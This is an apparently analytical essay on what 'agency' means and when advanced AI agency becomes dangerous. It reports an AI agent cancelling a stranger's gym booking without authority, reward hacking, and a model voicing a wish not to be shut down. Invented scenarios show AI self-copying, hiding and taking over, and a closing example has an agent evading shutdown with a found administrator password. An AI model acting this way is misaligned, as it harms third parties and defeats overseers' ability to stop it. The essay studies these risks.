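# Will Advanced AI Be Agentic in a Dangerous Sense? The Meanings of Agency and the Dispute over Them

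## What "agent" and "agency" mean in different uses

In the broadest sense, an agent is something that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. Researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will have a dangerous kind of agency, meaning that it will pursue outcomes past the limits people set for it, or resist correction, to the point of causing a catastrophe. They disagree partly because they expect AI systems to turn out differently, and partly because "agent" means different things to lawyers, economists, philosophers, computer scientists and software companies.

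### Acting for someone else

In law an agent is a delegate. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act for the other, the principal, and under her control. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent owes the principal loyalty. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* gives as one example of disloyalty a commodities broker who sees a customer's order coming and trades for his own account first. He is competing with his client, and a large enough trade also moves the price against the client. Control matters as much as loyalty. DeMott explains that a principal can give new instructions while the work is under way and can end the agent's authority even when doing so breaks a contract.

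Economists kept the idea of delegation but loosened the other requirements. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) defines agency as any arrangement in which one person engages another to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. The "principal-agent problem" is that the agent has interests of their own.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram applied the delegate sense of "agent" to a state of mind. In his obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks, and in some versions about two thirds continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram's explanation, quoted in Scientific American Mind's *How Communities Shape Our Morals*, was that they were in an "agentic state", in which people see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. Some dispute this because of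 how participants responded to the four scripted prompts the experimenter used when they hesitated. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that the first three prompts, which were requests, generally worked, while participants refused the fourth, which was a direct order. If participants had been in a state of mind for taking orders, the order should have worked better than the requests. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that a polite request from an authority already works as an order, and that the fourth prompt told participants they had no choice after the experimenter had promised they could leave.

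Whoever is right about the psychology, Milgram used "agentic" to mean obedient, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in AI safety. The legal sense differs in the same way. An AI system that resisted shutdown would fail the law's test for an agent because its principal would have lost control of it, but a safety researcher would take the resistance as a sign that the system had become an agent.

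### Sensing, acting and using tools

Computer science defines an agent much more broadly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, the parts that produce effects, such as a motor or a switch. A home thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and turns the heating on when the reading drops below a set point. *Intelligent Agents*, a set of course notes from UMBC, takes this definition from AI's standard textbook and adds that not every AI problem needs the concept of an agent.

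That definition is too broad to separate dangerous agents from harmless ones, and the textbook focuses mostly on a further idea, the rational agent. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) calls an agent rational when it does the right thing. It suggests, as a first approximation, that the right action is the one that will make the agent most successful, so someone has to decide how to measure success.

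Companies that sell "AI agents" use the term more narrowly, for a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to generate text) that other software, known as the scaffold, runs in a loop with tools. The model outputs a step, such as running a program's tests. The scaffold carries out the step, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the system reaches a limit on time or cost. A coding agent told to fix a bug will read the files, edit one, run the tests, and edit again if they fail.

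*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogues AI agents, though it acknowledges that the term has no widely accepted definition. It used a loose test of four features that come in degrees, including goal-directedness, and found 67 systems that met it at the end of 2024. Fifty of these specialised in software engineering or in operating computers. The line between a chatbot and an agent was a judgement of degree, since the index excluded anything without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could already search the web. It also excluded many customer-service systems that are called "agentic".

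### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Philosophers mostly started from human action. They wanted to explain the difference between what a person does and what merely happens to her, such as between raising an arm and having it jerk upwards in a spasm. Donald Davidson, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), argued that a person acts for a reason, made up of a desire (or some other favourable attitude) and a belief, which both makes sense of the action and causes it. For example, someone switches on the kettle because she wants tea and believes that boiling water is the way to get it.

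A causal account grew out of this idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls it the standard theory. On this theory, a being is an agent if its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. The unintended effects of its intentional actions also count as things it did. For example, if a woman turns on a light at home and this alerts a burglar she didn't know was there, alerting the burglar is something she did.

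Intentions are on the list largely because of Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that no combination of desire and belief amounts to an intention. A desire only inclines a person towards an action, while an intention commits her to it until she has reason to reconsider, and leads her to make further plans. Somebody who would like to visit Lisbon may do nothing about it for years, but somebody who intends to go in May has to find the money and a flight and cancel whatever clashes. On this account, a machine could be a halfway case, with a model of the world and a ranking of outcomes but nothing that commits it to a course of action.

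Most of the standard theory's problems come from the phrase "in the right way". Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and realises that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. A desire and a belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers have not agreed on how to fix this problem. Others object that the theory demands too much of an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 a "minimal agency" that requires no mental representation of a goal, only an organism that regulates its interactions with its environment and sustains itself through metabolism. A bacterium qualifies, but AI systems do not because they have no metabolism.

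In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit applied the belief-and-desire account of agency to organisations. In List's later version of the test, a group is an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. It is an agent in its own right to the extent that its attitudes do not reduce readily to those of its members. A group's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose a board of three will buy a factory only if the purchase is both affordable and necessary. Ann thinks it is both, Ben thinks it is affordable but unnecessary, and Cara thinks it is necessary but unaffordable. If the board votes on each question separately, majorities will find the purchase affordable and necessary, so the board will buy a factory that two of its three members oppose buying.

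### Agency as what predicts behaviour

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described how an observer can predict a thing's behaviour by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. If this strategy predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", the thing is what Dennett called an intentional system, and it does not have to pass any deeper test. For example, an opponent who knows nothing about a chess program's code can still expect it to take an undefended queen.

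Dennett thought that attributing desires to an object should help people predict what it will do. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing they did not already know. Talking about what a thermostat "wants" works up to a point, though an engineer does better by thinking about the wiring, particularly when it breaks. Dennett saw only a gradual increase in the complexity of what the system represents between a thermostat and a human being, with no point at which real beliefs begin.

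### The utility maximiser and the self-starter

Decision theorists work with an idealised agent, the utility maximiser. It gives every outcome *o* a number *U(o)* on one fixed scale, and for each available action *a* it has an expected value

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes and *P(o | a)* is the probability of *o* if it takes action *a*. It always takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a chess program scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A risky move that wins half the time and loses 30 per cent of the time is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A quiet move that wins 30 per cent of the time and loses 5 per cent is worth 0.25, so the program plays the quiet move. People rarely behave so tidily, although John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if by such a scale.

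In everyday talk, by contrast, agency means initiative. A colleague with a lot of agency who finds the office closed looks up the manager's number and calls her. Psychologists study the related "sense of agency", a person's feeling of being in control of what she does. One proposed marker is how long the gap between an act and its result seems to last, since the gap seems longer to people acting under orders. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* (Akyüz, Marien and colleagues, 2024) uses this marker to study Milgram's "agentic shift", which it describes as a loss of the sense of agency. In this literature, then, a person who becomes more "agentic" feels less in control of what she does.

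How much initiative someone has is weak evidence of whom they work for. A spy abroad who works for a government has the same wide latitude as a burglar who works for himself.

### Behaviour and inner structure

Some of these definitions depend only on a system's behaviour, while others require particular internal states. Dennett's is behavioural, while Davidson's, Bratman's and List's account of groups are structural. The utility-maximiser definition can be either, depending on whether the system must actually compute expected values or only choose as if it did. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, has used both approaches. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, he defined agentic planning structurally, as making and executing plans using objectives and a model of the world. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), he relied on the behavioural assumption that one can predict certain advanced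 systems well by treating them as if they had goals and reasoned about how to reach them.

The choice of definition affects what a developer can find out before releasing a system. Under a behavioural definition, she can run the system through test situations and check whether goal-based predictions come true, but her results cover only those situations. A system that looks like a passive assistant on a hundred short tasks might look quite different after a month of running a business, and she can't settle the question by reading its code. Under a structural definition, she can, in principle, look for something that works as a goal or a plan before it shows in behaviour, and perhaps leave it out of the next design.

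She has to know what to look for. In an old-fashioned chess program, the rule for scoring positions is written in commented code, but a neural network consists of billions of numbers set by training, which nobody has labelled. Dennett went further and argued that an internal state counts as a representation only because it helps regulate a system whose behaviour the intentional stance already predicts. If he is right, she has to study the system's behaviour before she can identify its representations by inspecting it.

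That seems too strong. Engineers often succeed when they try to build goal-seeking systems with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding its successes, so they must be able to predict something about a system's agency from its design. Ruling agency out by inspection is much harder, because animals, firms and programs produce similar purposive behaviour through very different mechanisms. The absence of any one familiar mechanism is therefore little evidence that a system lacks agency.

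### Six cases

The definitions disagree most visibly over ordinary things. Several of the verdicts here are open to argument, especially those on chatbots and coding agents.

| | Delegate | Senses and acts | Language model with tools | Beliefs, desires, intentions | Intentional stance helps | Utility maximiser | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes | No | No | Barely | No, follows a rule | No |
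| GPS navigator | No, only advises | Yes, if advice is action | No | Partly | A little | Roughly, over travel time | No |
| Chess engine | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Roughly, over game results | No |
| Chatbot | Loosely | Yes | Only if it has tools | Disputed | Often | No | Little |
| Coding agent | Loosely, not in law | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Often | No known fixed scale | Some |
| Corporation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for List and Pettit | Yes | Only in economic models | Yes |

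The GPS navigator and the chess engine come closest to the utility maximiser, and people don't generally worry about either. The navigator has a map, a destination and a plan, and it replans whenever the driver misses a turn, but the driver controls the car. The chess engine calculates far ahead but typically searches afresh after its opponent replies, so it has little that Bratman would call an intention.

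The coding agent, by contrast, changes files, runs commands and keeps going when a step fails, though nobody has identified a single scale of value that it maximises. So even if no AI product on sale is a utility maximiser, some still act without step-by-step direction.

The disputed cells come from the split between defining agency by behaviour and defining it by internal structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a follower of Dennett has no obvious reason to deny intentional agency to artificial systems, whereas a realist requires genuine internal representations, and it is far from obvious that these systems have the right states. In law, an agent must be a person who consents, which can include a corporation but not a piece of software.

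### One property or several

The senses may differ because people are describing different parts of one thing, or because "agency" is a convenient summary of several things. Philosophers would ask whether agency is a natural kind, a category like gold whose boundary does not depend on our interests.

Sceptics about agency start with human beings, the usual model of an agent. They see a person as a collection of impulses, habits, emotions and rules of thumb that often conflict. Derek Parfit argued that a person's identity over time is no further fact beyond certain connections, chiefly psychological ones, and that "the same person" is a useful description that can break down in strange cases. Sceptics make a parallel claim about agency. They say that once we know how a system represents the world, how far ahead it plans, what it holds constant when circumstances change and who can stop it,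 there is no further question about whether it is "really" an agent. On this view, the word "agent" summarises such facts, and the summary works well when people deal with one another but may mislead them about machines.

Our confidence in the boundary between agents and other things may reflect how human perception works. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944 that people readily see desires and beliefs in the movements of animated objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* discuss a proposal by Sims (2019) that our mature concept of an agent descends from a minimal mind-reading mechanism, which disposes us to treat agents as a distinct kind of entity. If Sims is right, a strong feeling that agents form a kind is evidence about human perception. The entry concludes, more mildly, that the standard theory describes one central kind, intentional agency, and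 leaves room for others.

The sceptics worry about the picture of the future that follows from treating agency as a single property with an ideal form. The utility maximiser is the obvious candidate for that form, so every actual system starts to look like an unfinished version of it. One reply is that this confuses the utility maximiser with the looser idea of a system organised around goals. A person can reject the utility maximiser as a model of real agents and still keep the looser idea, and many warnings about AI depend only on that.

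Another reply appeals to a standard associated with W. V. Quine, which judges a category by how useful it is in successful theories. Agency meets that standard about as well as many concepts in biology. Similarly, List and Pettit prefer whichever description best lets people predict and intervene, even if a more fundamental one is available. I think these replies are sound, but they show that the concept is useful, which the sceptics never denied.

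A third reply has more force against them. Natural selection has produced many animals that sense, move and pursue what they need, and reinforcement learning produces programs with some of the same traits. If separate processes keep producing the same cluster of features, the cluster is more than a habit of description. The practical question is whether those features tend to occur together. If they do, a coding agent that grows more persistent gives some reason to expect that later systems will also guard their own operation. If they do not, each of the other traits needs its own test. The navigator and the coding agent suggest that the features can occur separately, since the navigator plans without acting and the coding agent acts without any known fixed scale of value. But engineers built both for fairly narrow jobs, and training on long, open-ended work may make the features more likely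 to occur together.

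## Which features of agency are useful and which are dangerous

People want some features of agency in an AI system and fear others, so it matters whether developers can separate them. Useful agency is the capacity to carry out a delegated task by choosing one's own steps, within limits that the person delegating it would accept. Dangerous agency is the pursuit of outcomes beyond authorised limits, or despite correction, by a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe by doing so. An assistant that books a holiday by comparing fares, picking a flight and filling in the forms has useful agency. If it paid for an upgrade with a stranger's credit card, it would exceed its limits but would not cause a catastrophe. Much misbehaviour by AI systems likewise fits neither definition.

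### Dividing agency into features

Several researchers list features of agency that a system can have to different degrees, rather than asking whether it is an agent. Their lists differ because they serve different purposes.

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) argues against the view that developers fully control what their systems do. It names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person stepping in. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. Long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time,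 and predictions about the distant future. In the paper's example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine types the queries, reads the papers and compiles the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, but the user no longer chooses which papers to include. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues say these robots lack agency because their actions stay inside the factory and affect only the product.

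*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) identifies three features that would make an AI system's pursuit of power a threat to humanity: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning has the structural meaning described earlier. A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power. The Go program AlphaGo plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request is not a planner in Carlsmith's sense unless it writes the plan to promote an objective of its own. A system that can only answer questions could still be a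 planner in this sense.

The debate over whether AI systems will seek influence has produced a list of six traits. A system has self-awareness if it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Planning means considering many possible courses of action, including long ones, and consequentialism means choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. Scale is sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future. A coherent system works as a whole to carry out the plan it judges best, and a flexible one changes the plan when circumstances change. All six traits come in degrees. People, for instance, are only partly consequentialist, since they often follow a rule even when breaking it would bring a better result.

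The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton list seven capacities in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper updated in July 2026. The capacities are representation (of the environment, the system's own state and the actions open to it), goal-directedness, expectation (assigning values to those actions), decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy, which means exercising the other six without outside control. Chai and Railton call a system's scores on these capacities its "agential profile" and decline to rank profiles on a single scale. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a room's layout and starts itself when it detects dust has a low profile, and so does a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef.

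In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung builds on the list by Chan and colleagues. He keeps goal-directedness, planning and directness of impact, which he calls efficacy, and adds autonomy and intentionality. Autonomy, in his sense, includes starting to act without a prompt, as a cat does and ChatGPT does not. Intentionality means acting for reasons. On his proposal, a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, whether or not it is conscious.

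| Feature | Chan and colleagues | Carlsmith | Six traits | Chai and Railton | Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues a goal | Yes | Within planning | As consequentialism | Yes | Yes |
| Plans many steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds its own method | Yes | Not separately | Partly, as flexibility | Within planning | Within autonomy |
| Acts without a person in between | Yes | Not required | No | As autonomy | As efficacy |
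| Learns from results | No | Not required | No | Yes | Within autonomy |
| Models itself or its own power | No | Yes | As self-awareness | Within representation | As reflection on reasons |
| Weighs distant, large-scale effects | Only in time | Not required | Yes | No | Only in time |
| Outperforms the best humans | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Every list of the features of agency includes planning, but none includes resistance to correction, which is half of the definition of dangerous agency. Dung's account of goal-directedness comes closest, because he counts something as a system's goal only if the system tries to maintain it against disturbances. Correction by a person is one such disturbance, so a system that can foresee correction may resist it as part of ordinary goal pursuit, without a separate drive to resist.

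As with the navigator and the coding agent, these features can occur separately. A factory robot acts without supervision but chooses almost nothing, while AlphaGo plans deeply but can affect only a game. Chai and Railton nevertheless argue that the capacities they describe form a "functional kind", working together to let a system pursue a goal over time. Acting gives a system feedback, which improves its model of the world and so its plans. A developer who has built some of the capacities therefore has a commercial reason, but not a need, to add the others.

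### What each feature offers and what it risks

Freedom over method is the feature users need most. Chai and Railton point out that nobody could use a driverless taxi if they had to specify every action needed to reach their destination. Chan and colleagues add that a system with this freedom searches a larger range of solutions and may find one that a person would have missed, as AlphaGo did with a move against Lee Sedol that looked like nonsense at the time. But the larger range also includes solutions nobody wants. When researchers trained a system to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners, it left the course and circled endlessly, scoring highly without finishing the race. This is usually called reward hacking. It depends on goal-directedness as well as freedom over method, because a system needs a goal before it can find a bad way to achieve it. Chan and colleagues also cite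 evidence that reward hacking can increase abruptly as models grow, because more capable models are better at finding loopholes.

Directness of impact saves the user's time and may save her life in a car that has to swerve, but it also means that nobody catches a mistake before it takes effect. Dung distinguishes a person "in the loop", who acts on information from the system, from a person "on the loop", who supervises and corrects a system that acts for itself. This feature is the easiest to adjust because it depends largely on permissions. A user can let an agent read her email and still require it to ask before it sends anything.

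Planning is harder to divide into useful and dangerous parts. A job with many steps needs intermediate goals, and a system that can work these out can also work out that money, or its own continued operation, would help with almost anything. The claim that such subgoals serve a wide range of final goals is called instrumental convergence. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Perez and others in which further reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express goals of this kind, including persuading its operator not to shut it off, though apparently nobody had told it to. They warn against reading much into this, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. Planning also makes supervision harder, because someone who approves an agent's decisions one at a time may never see what they are meant to achieve together.

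Flexibility is also both useful and dangerous. A coding agent that fails a test and tries another repair is doing what its user wants. If a password-protected server refuses the same agent access and it tries another way in, it is using the same ability to get around an obstacle that somebody put there deliberately. Unless its goal or training distinguishes faults from prohibitions, it will treat them alike. Chai and Railton note that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, played better as its developers removed human input, and they conclude that autonomy helps a system learn. That conclusion is most secure for board games, where the program cannot make an illegal move however much freedom it has.

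Coherence is also both useful and dangerous. A group of agents that keep undoing one another's edits accomplishes nothing, but disagreement within the group could also interrupt a bad plan.

A system's model of itself can improve safety as well as threaten it. Chai and Railton cite the control-theory principle that an effective regulator needs a model of the process it regulates and of its own ability to affect that process. A system with such a model could estimate which of its own habits lead to harm, but it could also predict when people would switch it off. Under Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness, a system's models must let it answer, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to prevent a shutdown. The system must also use those models in making its plans. A chatbot could therefore explain in detail how a machine might evade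 shutdown and still fail the test, if it didn't use that knowledge to plan. This distinction matters because removing the knowledge from a system trained on human writing would be difficult and would make it worse at many other tasks.

Advanced capability differs from the other features because it determines how much good or harm a system can do, rather than how it behaves. A system that tries to gain power is a nuisance if it is clumsy, but it could cause a catastrophe if it can hack better than any human. The same hacking skill would also be very valuable to a customer who wanted her network tested.

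As a system's goals grow in scale, its danger increases faster than its usefulness. Most tasks people delegate are limited in time and scope, such as preparing a class for Thursday or fixing a fault in one program. An agent whose goal ends on Thursday has little use for extra money or for still being in operation next year, but both would help an agent whose goal covers the whole world or several decades. A task can require long-term planning without a large goal, as a month-long software project does. Some work does seem to require large goals, and the usual example is a chief executive's job. Even there, people could often divide the work into bounded tasks and review each result, though the work would be slower and the pieces would fit together less well.

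Persistence against correction is the most dangerous feature relative to its usefulness. It is easy to mistake for persistence against obstacles, such as retrying after a website crashes, which users value. But an agent that keeps trying after its user has told it to stop is out of control. Carlsmith explains why this is the difference that matters for catastrophe. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up. Similarly, a system that isn't seeking power can cause harm only with the power it already has, and it won't fight to keep that power when people intervene.

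Chai and Railton would not want an agent simply to do as it is told, because users can be malicious. They argue that the world would be no safer if such people had full control of powerful agents. They compare agents with children, who from the age of three or four begin to resist adult requests that they see as harmful or unfair. They also admit that AI agents lack the sociable dispositions that evolution gave children, so more autonomy brings more risk. Their argument is a good one for agents that refuse harmful orders, but a much weaker one for agents that resist being stopped, because an agent can decline to help with a crime and still accept a shutdown. The exceptions to accepting a shutdown are small. For example, a driverless car should not cut its engine in the fast lane when a passenger presses "stop", but it can pull over within a minute, and the operator keeps control throughout.

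### The Pilates booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that a Melbourne man, Andrew, had asked an AI agent to get him into a Pilates class that was often overbooked. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks online, and Willison (2026) identifies the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Minutes later, Andrew learned that the agent had found a way to book classes several weeks ahead, well beyond what the gym allowed. He was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by cancelling a real customer's place: "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). The cancellation went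 through, and Andrew moved from fourth to third.

Andrew asked the agent to put the stranger back, but it could not. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the stranger would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue, and Andrew then had the agent write to the gym's software supplier about the flaw.

Some retellings embellish the story. IBTimes UK says the agent took first place for Andrew, which contradicts the agent's own message. Most of the account also comes from Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products and has since deleted his blog post about the episode. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security agency, treats the case as a warning about AI agents, but it relays the ABC's report and does not claim a separate investigation.

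If the report is accurate, freedom over method, flexibility and a little planning made the agent useful. Andrew never explained how the booking system worked, and the agent found out for itself. Directness of impact made this harmful, because the agent could send a cancellation as easily as it could look up a timetable, and it did what Andrew had only asked about.

The traits that most worry Carlsmith had almost no part in the cancellation. Cancelling a reservation through an unguarded interface doesn't require superhuman ability or an understanding of power, and the agent's goal was very small in scale. Chai and Railton's seven capacities suggest instead that the agent lacked something. As far as its behaviour shows, it represented the stranger as an entry in a queue and gave no weight to the stranger's loss when it compared its options.

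The simplest change to the agent's profile would be to require approval before any action that it cannot undo or that alters somebody else's booking. This would reduce its directness for those actions without changing its planning or flexibility. It would not have prevented the early bookings, since those altered only Andrew's own reservations. IBTimes UK reports that the gym's website showed members a limit that its underlying software did not enforce. The agent would therefore also have needed a rule to use only the options the gym offers its members. With both restrictions, it could still have booked any open class.

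Neither restriction would have given an agent an honest way to move Andrew up the waiting list. He could gain a place only if someone ahead of him lost one, so the useful result was also the harm. The best an agent could have done was to tell him to wait. Asking for approval is also difficult in practice because somebody has to decide in advance which actions need it. That is manageable for one gym, but an agent that works across the internet will constantly face actions nobody has classified, and it may have to judge for itself which ones are irreversible.

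The episode fits neither working definition. The agent went further than Andrew would accept, so its agency at that point was not useful, but it did little damage and did not resist when he objected. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that incidents like this show an alignment problem, in which a system pursues its objective in a way its operator did not intend, and he cautioned against treating every one as "rogue AI". Schneier, also speaking to Anadolu, imagined an AI that hacks an airline's database to get its user onto a full flight. His example has nearly the same features as the real case, but the stakes are higher.

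### Danger from following orders

If Andrew had been delighted, the cancellation would have been within limits he accepted, and the definition of useful agency would cover it, even though the stranger was no better off. One argument against worrying too much about agency relies on this gap in the definition. It uses four invented scenarios, all set in 2028, in which AI systems do harm while following instructions.

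In one scenario, a financial firm tells a model to trade only with the funds it has been given. The model keeps to that limit, but it has access to the firm's data, and some of its most profitable strategies involve trading ahead of the firm's own customers. The staff who review the trades cannot follow its reasoning, and nobody notices. In another, a group that wants to blackmail a government asks a system for a plan and tells it to keep the project secret. The system settles on a kidnapping and, to test whether it would work, arranges a trial run on an arbitrary person. The group, unaware of the trial, decides that the plan is too risky and shuts the system down, leaving the victim locked in a room without food or water.

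The other two scenarios end on a larger scale. In the first, a laboratory's safety team asks a partly trained model to build an autonomous version of itself. The model copies itself onto an outside network, but the team reports that the attempt failed. The copy concludes from published warnings that an autonomous AI must be malevolent, so it begins to hide and gather resources. In the second, a company tells a system to be self-aware and choose its own goals. The system picks goals that look harmless, such as making money and becoming more reliable, and its builders approve. It consults them less and less while paying them large dividends, and it ends up controlling nearly all the capital on earth.

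The argument's two conclusions are that less agency need not mean less danger and that following orders can produce autonomy. The scenarios support the second much better. A person can instruct a system to copy itself, keep secrets or set its own goals, and a system that obeys may acquire features its designers never intended. If an AI seizes control, the harm to its victims is the same whether the cause was a flaw in its training or a careless user's request.

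The first conclusion holds only for limited harms. The trading system has no goal beyond its assigned job, yet it cheats customers. The kidnapping scenario shows that a shutdown can come too late, since harm already under way may continue without the machine. But by the time the scenarios reach catastrophe, the systems have acquired long-range plans and large resources, and people can no longer direct them. That is a reason to watch how systems acquire these dangerous features, but it doesn't make the features any less dangerous. The scenarios are also invented, so they can show that a path is conceivable but not how likely it is. The last one assumes that a system with modest goals would go on to take over the economy, which is much of what the wider dispute is about.

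A better case for large-scale harm from systems with little agency involves many of them at once. Chan and colleagues describe harms that build up from small decisions, and cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise rents across the United States. They also describe how separate groups could each hand over more decisions to AI out of self-interest, until people collectively have little say. This could happen without any system resisting anyone. Carlsmith would presumably reply that people can notice and correct such a process because nothing is working to stop them. The rent algorithm gives him some support, since people did notice it, though only after tenants had paid the rents it set.

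The distinction between useful and dangerous agency still holds, with two amendments. First, it applies to what a system does in a particular setting, because a system with the same profile could organise a surprise party or an abduction. Second, "authorised" has to mean more than "approved by whoever typed the instruction". A company can authorise its system to choose its own goals, but the company has no authority over other people's property, so a takeover of the economy would count as dangerous agency even if the company's directors had approved every step.

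## The view that highly capable AI will be dangerously agentic by default

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect developers to build a dangerously agentic system without intending to, because the abilities that make a system good at difficult work also make it hard to stop. "By default" means that this will happen unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. People who take the danger seriously disagree about the odds. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, reports that a small but vocal group regards human extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI, while others think a catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against.

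### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. In the table, "such systems" means systems with the three features described earlier: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

| Premise | Does it depend on agency? |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | Yes, since planning is part of the description |
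| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | Yes, since the incentives must favour planners and not just capable software |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | Yes, since planning connects a flawed goal to power |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, over $1 trillion in all | Yes, for the same reason |
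| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Partly, but also on the systems' abilities and on how people respond |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | No, this is a judgement about value |

Carlsmith thought the first premise was about 65 per cent likely. He put the chance that all six premises hold and lead to catastrophe at about 5 per cent, which he raised to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. His original figures imply that, if such systems become feasible, the chance that the other five premises all hold is about 8 per cent (0.05 / 0.65). So a person can accept that capable planning systems will be built and still expect to avoid a catastrophe.

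Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in the second premise. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, he says that manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would happily buy fire-resistant ones. Similarly, developers might end up with systems that plan because planning is useful, because the most efficient training methods produce it, or because it emerges in a sophisticated system without anyone intending it. He puts most weight on usefulness, which also creates commercial pressure to build agents.

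### From solving problems to wanting things

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that capability and agency are hard to separate. He says a system "wants" an outcome, in a behaviourist sense that implies nothing about feelings, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares use "wants" in the same way in *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

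Long real-world tasks are full of surprises. A system that switches to a new target at each one won't finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares concludes that finishing such tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact. A reviewer of his essay imagined an investor and someone worried about AI who both notice that language models rarely pursue long projects on their own. The worried person finds this reassuring, but the investor sees it as a fault to fix, and the reason for reassurance disappears if the investor's engineers succeed.

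Another supplement to the book, *The Road to Wanting*, describes how wanting could develop by degrees. A thermostat whose thermometer sticks at 67°F will run the heater indefinitely. A digger wasp is only a little more flexible. She drags a cricket to her burrow, then inspects the burrow before taking the cricket inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, one wasp dragged it back and inspected again, and he could repeat this forty times. A wasp from another colony skipped the inspection after two or three rounds, as if she had learned that her policy was failing. At the far end of the scale, a driver who knows the street map, rather than just a memorised list of turns, can plan a journey she has never made. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a little planning improves performance, so natural selection kept reinforcing it and minds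 became more "wantlike".

An invented example shows how this skill could become dangerous. A museum asks an AI agent to move its catalogue of 400,000 objects to a new database by the end of the month, and the agent's goal is to transfer as many records as it can. When the server starts to crash, the agent works out that the batches are too big, makes them smaller, and writes a short program that restarts the transfer whenever it stops. The staff are pleased until an archivist sees that the agent is garbling the dates. She stops the transfer, but a minute later the program restarts it. She then cancels the agent's password, but the agent finds an old administrator password in a settings file and continues the transfer.

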